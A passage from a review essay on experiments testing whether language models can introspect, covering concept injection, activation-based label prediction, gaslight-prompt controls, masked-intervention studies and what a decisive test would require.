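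If the requirement is taken literally, no task of this second kind could meet it. Without an intervention, the text and the model's weights determine the activations, which determine the label. Anyone with the weights can run the model and compute y, so I(t; y) is also 1 bit. The requirement makes sense only for an observer who lacks the weights or has limited computing power. Song and colleagues' August 2025 definition deals with this by allowing third parties no more computation than the model uses.

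Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Comsa and Shanahan had counted a correct report of temperature as introspection under their lightweight definition. Song and colleagues asked four OpenAI and Google models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. All four nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. When the models judged sentences written at clearly high or low temperatures, they were no more accurate on their own sentences than on those of other models, and no better than chance on either.

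Temperature is hard for any transformer to detect, though, because the sampling program applies it after the network has computed its output scores. The network could detect it only by comparing the chosen tokens with its own predictions. Concept injection changes the activations themselves. Whether access to an injection is privileged under this definition depends on whether the third party may read activations too. In OLMo 3 32B, a linear probe found the altered sentence more often than the model did, and a probe takes very little compute once the model has run. But the definition also excludes third parties with special knowledge of the situation, and training that probe required known injections.

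A model with privileged access would still have to meet Singh and colleagues' second requirement, a second-order process. Research on people suggests what evidence for one might look like. Two people can be equally good at a task while one is much better at telling which of their own answers are right. Disturbing some prefrontal regions can make people's confidence less accurate without affecting their performance. Unlike a first-order failure, which gives a wrong answer, a second-order failure can give a right answer with the wrong confidence. Researchers would need to find a similar separation inside a language model.

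### Predicting labels made from one's own activations

Neuroscientists can train people to change their own brain activity by showing them a running score of it. Someone who is afraid of spiders, for example, might look at pictures of spiders and try to lower a fear score. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama and Qwen models. They call the method neurofeedback, and Singh and colleagues call it biofeedback.

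The sentences come from a dataset about ethics and describe moral or immoral behaviour in the first person. For each one, the researchers average the model's activations over the tokens, project the average onto a chosen axis, and assign a label based on whether the result is above a cut-off. If the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the cut-off is 1, a sentence with an average activation of (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2 and gets label 1, while a sentence with (2, −1) has a projection of 0.4 and gets label 0. The model then reads up to several hundred labelled sentences and predicts the label of a new one. Nothing in the prompt explains where the labels come from.

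Ji-An and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on an axis from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences, and on axes that were principal components. The model improved with more examples on both kinds of axis. It did best on the morality axis, and better on the first few components than on later ones, but it stayed well below a theoretical best learner. The researchers conclude that models can monitor their activations, but only within a space that has far fewer dimensions than the activations themselves.

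Singh and colleagues repeated the procedure and added two controls. In the first, they trained linear probes to predict the labels from the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. These probes did as well as the model. They predicted the labels for the first principal component almost perfectly, though that component might seem too abstract to infer from a sentence. A model could therefore succeed by learning which kinds of sentence get which label, as in any classification task.

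The second control removed the connection with morality by training the probe on random labels. This gave an axis with no obvious meaning, which the experimenters used to label new sentences. These labels still came from the model's activations, so a model that could read its activations should have been able to learn them, but accuracy fell close to the baseline.

An axis like this is also harder to learn for reasons unrelated to introspection. With fewer examples than dimensions, many axes fit the examples equally well, so the examples don't determine which one to use for the next sentence. The researchers got the same result with a Qwen model whose context was long enough for the examples to outnumber the dimensions. A probe trained on the same activations and the same number of examples would be a fairer comparison. If that probe could learn the random labels and the model couldn't, the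 model would be failing to use information in its activations.

#### Beliefs in conflict

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels that concern a conflict between what a model has learned and what the prompt claims. In one example, the prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and asks where he worked, but the model has learned that he worked in Paris. To measure how dominant a belief is, the researchers copy activations from many layers and tokens into a separate prompt, let the model continue, and count how often the belief appears. They sort the results into three classes, and the model must predict the class from examples.

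Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance for classes of equal size. Probes that were given only the embeddings of two names, such as "Paris" and "London", were right in 48% to 54%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the names indicate how common something is in the training data, which affects both how well a model remembers a fact and how easily a prompt overrides it. The comparison favours the probes, which had 450 training examples while the models had 30, but it still shows that the names contain enough information to explain the models' modest success.

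The belief study also includes an experiment that someone with access only to the text could not pass. The researchers injected an activation that encodes the prompt's claim ("London") while leaving the text unchanged. The model then predicted more dominance for that belief and less for its own, and the researchers take this as causal evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that a model that estimates dominance from the names would change its predictions in the same way, because the injection changes its representation of the names. Their objection seems right, because the experiment shows only that the prediction depends on an internal state, which is true of any prediction the model makes.

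#### Controlling a score without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write a sentence that would get a particular label, and the models often succeeded. But a model given examples of kind sentences with label 1 can get that label by writing another kind sentence. In September 2026, Aoki and colleagues ruled this out by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from a probe on its activations, such as a probe for positive sentiment, and had to raise the score without being told what the probe measured.

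The score rewarded positive activations in one condition, rewarded negative activations in another, and was random in a third. On neutral sentences from film reviews, the average reading at the middle layer became more positive in all three conditions, so most of the change was unrelated to the feedback. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets.

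A model could have some control over its activations and still fail this task, because it gets only one number per turn and has to discover which of thousands of directions that number reflects. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses a different method to separate three possible explanations for a score that moves as instructed. The model may have chosen its sentences from clues in the conversation, chosen them by consulting its own activations, or changed how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Having another model write the sentences rules out the second explanation. As the title indicates, the study found only limited control.

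### An altered prompt or altered activations?

Concept injection avoids the problem with the labels because the text is the same whether or not a concept is injected. Singh and colleagues accept that success at this task shows privileged access, but they object that the model only has to tell a normal trial from a strange one, so it may be reporting strangeness in general.

They therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", which leaves the activations untouched but begins the prompt with lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every response. They used 32 concepts, including sushi, malice and Zurich. In one version of the test, the model could answer only that there was an injected thought or that there was nothing. In the other, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. The researchers chose the injection layer and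 strength at which each model detected injections most accurately.

| Model | Two possible answers | Three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Detects many injections with very few false alarms, but also calls gaslight trials injections | Near chance, with too many answers of "injected thought" |
| Qwen3 32B | Same pattern as Llama | Mostly answers that nothing happened |
| Gemma 3 27B | No false alarms; reports an injection in 10.9% of injected trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials | Guesses on both kinds of intervention |
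| Qwen2.5 72B | Reports no injections, but calls 3.8% of gaslight trials injections | Answers that nothing happened |

The researchers worded each version in two ways, as plain instructions and as a conversation. Llama detected injections with both wordings, but Gemma did so only with the conversation. Results also varied widely between concepts, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points around Gemma's 10.9%. Whenever a model passed the version with two answers, it failed the version with three.

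Gemma's 48.5% is less damaging than it looks. A model that has just read twenty lines about an obsession with sushi, and has to choose between an injected thought and nothing, could reasonably pick the injected thought. With three possible answers, that choice is clearly a mistake, and a strange one, because the manipulation is visible in the text. Someone who had only the text could identify every gaslight trial and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67%. Llama scored near the chance level of 33%. It failed to use evidence that anyone can read, so we can infer little from its score about its access to evidence that only it has. The more natural conclusion is that these models' answers about tampering are unreliable in general, even when they are correct.

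Singh and colleagues don't treat the test as decisive in either direction. A system that monitors its own states could fail because it doesn't know where they came from, and one without any monitoring could pass by learning to recognize the typical signature of a steering vector. They expect that training could teach models to tell the two interventions apart. They conclude only that success with two answers isn't enough to show introspection.

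### Reports that bypass the state

Anomaly detection in this sense still depends on the altered state, but with causal bypassing, a report can be correct without depending on that state. Morris and Plunkett compare causal bypassing to someone saying they are judging risks by whatever examples come easily to mind. The statement may be true even if the person made it only because they read in a book that people do this.

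The commenter who doubted that concept injection avoids this problem imagined a playwright who is offered $1,000 to work the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks if they feel anything. The easiest way for the playwright to earn the money is to have the patient say yes and then describe an aardvark. Similarly, a model injected with "bread" might say "yes" because that lets it go on to mention bread.

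Lindsey's follow-up with a reworded prompt weakens this explanation. So does a result from Qwen3-235B, which detected injections about as often when they stopped before its answer began. Morris and Plunkett suggest a harder version of the test, in which the experimenter asks about one concept and injects another, such as asking about oceans and injecting bread. An injection that only made the model more likely to mention bread would be unlikely to make it say yes to a question about oceans.

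They also point out that a changed report would be conclusive if an experimenter could change one internal state and nothing else. Real interventions always change other things too, so someone has to judge whether the report could plausibly have come from a shortcut.

### A test with more controls

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, the experimenter changed one part of its computation, such as the residual stream at one layer, an attention head or a sparse-autoencoder feature. The model then answered questions about whether anything had changed, how sure it was, where the change was and what kind of thing had changed. In some trials the questions came before the model had written anything, and in others after it had finished the task.

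The design has three controls. In sham trials nothing changes, so a model that always claims a change gets no credit. A copy of the model that sees only the visible output shows how much a reader could infer. The third control is a random disturbance matched to the concept vector by its effect on the output, rather than by length as is usual. A concept vector can disrupt a model much more than a random vector of equal length, so with length matching, a model that noticed only the disruption would seem to notice the concept. Ferrara matched the effect in one model, overshot it in a second, and used random vectors of length 1 in the other six.

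No model's answers distinguished real changes from sham ones. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, and a statistical test showed that any advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points. Further tests with three models, several depths and four kinds of benchmark gave the same result.

Ferrara also showed that the method can detect this ability when a model has it. A model finetuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, with directions it had not seen in training. In two models without this training, a linear probe recognized the change at the site where it was made with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. In the last layer before the answer, a probe made no errors on new trials. The information therefore reaches the point where the model forms its answer, but the answer doesn't reflect it.

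The main result is less precise than it appears. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial that could be scored, which makes its AUROC exactly 0.5 whatever its activations contain. If other models were nearly as rigid, the narrow bound measures how firmly they hold to a default answer. Yet Qwen stated less confidence in its answer in altered trials than in sham trials, and this difference separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. The drop in confidence could be a trace of monitoring, or it could be the effect that Godet described, in which any disturbance weakens strong preferences. Measuring Qwen's confidence in answers to unrelated questions under the same disturbance would help distinguish these explanations.

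Ferrara concludes that current open models cannot introspect on this class of event. That is too broad, because the study's largest model has 15 billion parameters and the clearest cases of detection come from models with 27 to 405 billion. The experiments also differ in more than model size. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters could find an injected concept among ten tokens when the injections were strong and near the start of the network, and the concepts were selected for being easy to locate. Ferrara's study is better evidence that a small model's direct answer to "did anything change?" is uninformative, even when its activations contain the correct answer.

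### Could detecting an anomaly be introspection?

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. In their view, noticing an internally caused change counts as introspective under Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. Their ten-token task meets the first two conditions by design. Their evidence for the third is indirect and comes from the experiments on gate and router heads.

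Someone who says they feel dizzy is reporting how they feel, even if they don't know whether the floor is moving or their inner ear is at fault. Similarly, a model that confuses an obsessive prompt with an injection could be reporting something true about its state and be wrong only about the cause.

The two groups disagree mostly about what the internal signal has to represent. Zou and colleagues require only that the signal respond to a change in the model's own state and that the report depend on the signal. Singh and colleagues also require the signal to be *about* that state. They compare a simple detector to the metal strip in an old thermostat, which reliably bends when the room warms up. Calling the strip a representation of temperature explains nothing that its bending doesn't already explain. The same may be true of a feature that leads a model to say "something changed".

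Singh and colleagues call the work on the circuit in Gemma 3 27B an important first step towards the evidence they want, but they find it compatible with their own explanation. In their view, the way the circuit's carriers and gates behave doesn't show that any part of it represents the model's own processing. They take the large gain from one constant vector as a sign that much of what a model reports depends on the standard of evidence it learned in training.

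The three-way test also used Gemma, so experimenters could give the model the gaslight prompts and check whether they suppress the gates at layer 45. If the same carriers suppress the same gates, the circuit detects irregularity from any source. If the gates stay active and the model still claims an injection, the claim has another source, perhaps an ordinary reading of the prompt, and we learn little about the circuit from the three-way test.

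Requiring introspective reports to be detailed and accurate would disqualify many human reports too. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described how people make up explanations for their own behavior, and later work on memory found that the feeling of knowing something often comes from shallow cues such as familiarity. If human introspection often provides little more than a vague signal, which people then interpret, a model that notices a disturbance and guesses "apple" is not obviously worse.

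This reply works against people who think a model must identify the concept, but Singh and colleagues don't require that. They accept that detection can be accurate and ask what it consists of. Some theories also hold that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the same reasoning they use to understand others, and a model could satisfy such a theory fairly easily. The objection applies only to the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their internal states.

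Nisbett and Wilson's work also supports the critics. The forum post *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* points out that outside observers guessed the causes of people's behaviour as well as the people themselves did, and that this comparison made the result convincing. Binder and colleagues and Song and colleagues both made such a comparison for language models, so the post overstates its complaint that research on them has dropped it. The complaint is fairer for concept injection, where researchers have usually checked only whether a model's answers were correct.

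### What a decisive test would need

To establish privileged access, a test should keep the text the same across trials and avoid yes-or-no answers that a disturbance could sway. An observer who sees only the text and the model's output should attempt the same task. The ten-token task meets most of these conditions.

Experimenters must next distinguish what the signal is supposed to represent from what actually triggers it. A detector might, for example, respond to the length of the activations. It would then miss a rotation from (3, 4) to (5, 0), which changes the activation but leaves its length at 5, and it would raise a false alarm on some ordinary texts that produce unusually long activations. Singh and colleagues add that a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Added concepts, disabled attention heads and scrambled activations would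 all have to trigger it, including kinds that the model never met in training. Matching the interventions by their effect on the output, as Ferrara attempted, would rule out general damage as an explanation for the result.

Experimenters would also have to find the signal inside the network and intervene on it. Silencing it should stop the model from reporting an injection but preserve the injection's other effects, such as a tendency to write about bread. Activating it in a run with no injection should produce a false report without those effects. Together, these results would parallel the human cases in which confidence does not track performance. The experiments on Gemma's gates come close, but the same interventions would also have to leave its answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

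Finally, the rest of the network should use the signal as information about the model's own processing. There is little sign of this so far. After Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections, the models gave the wrong answers they were steered towards more often than before. A model might, for example, lower its confidence in an arithmetic answer when an injection disturbed the calculation, but not when an equally strong injection disturbed something irrelevant to the answer. If silencing the signal then made the model overconfident without changing its arithmetic, it would be hard to argue that the signal only triggers the word "yes".
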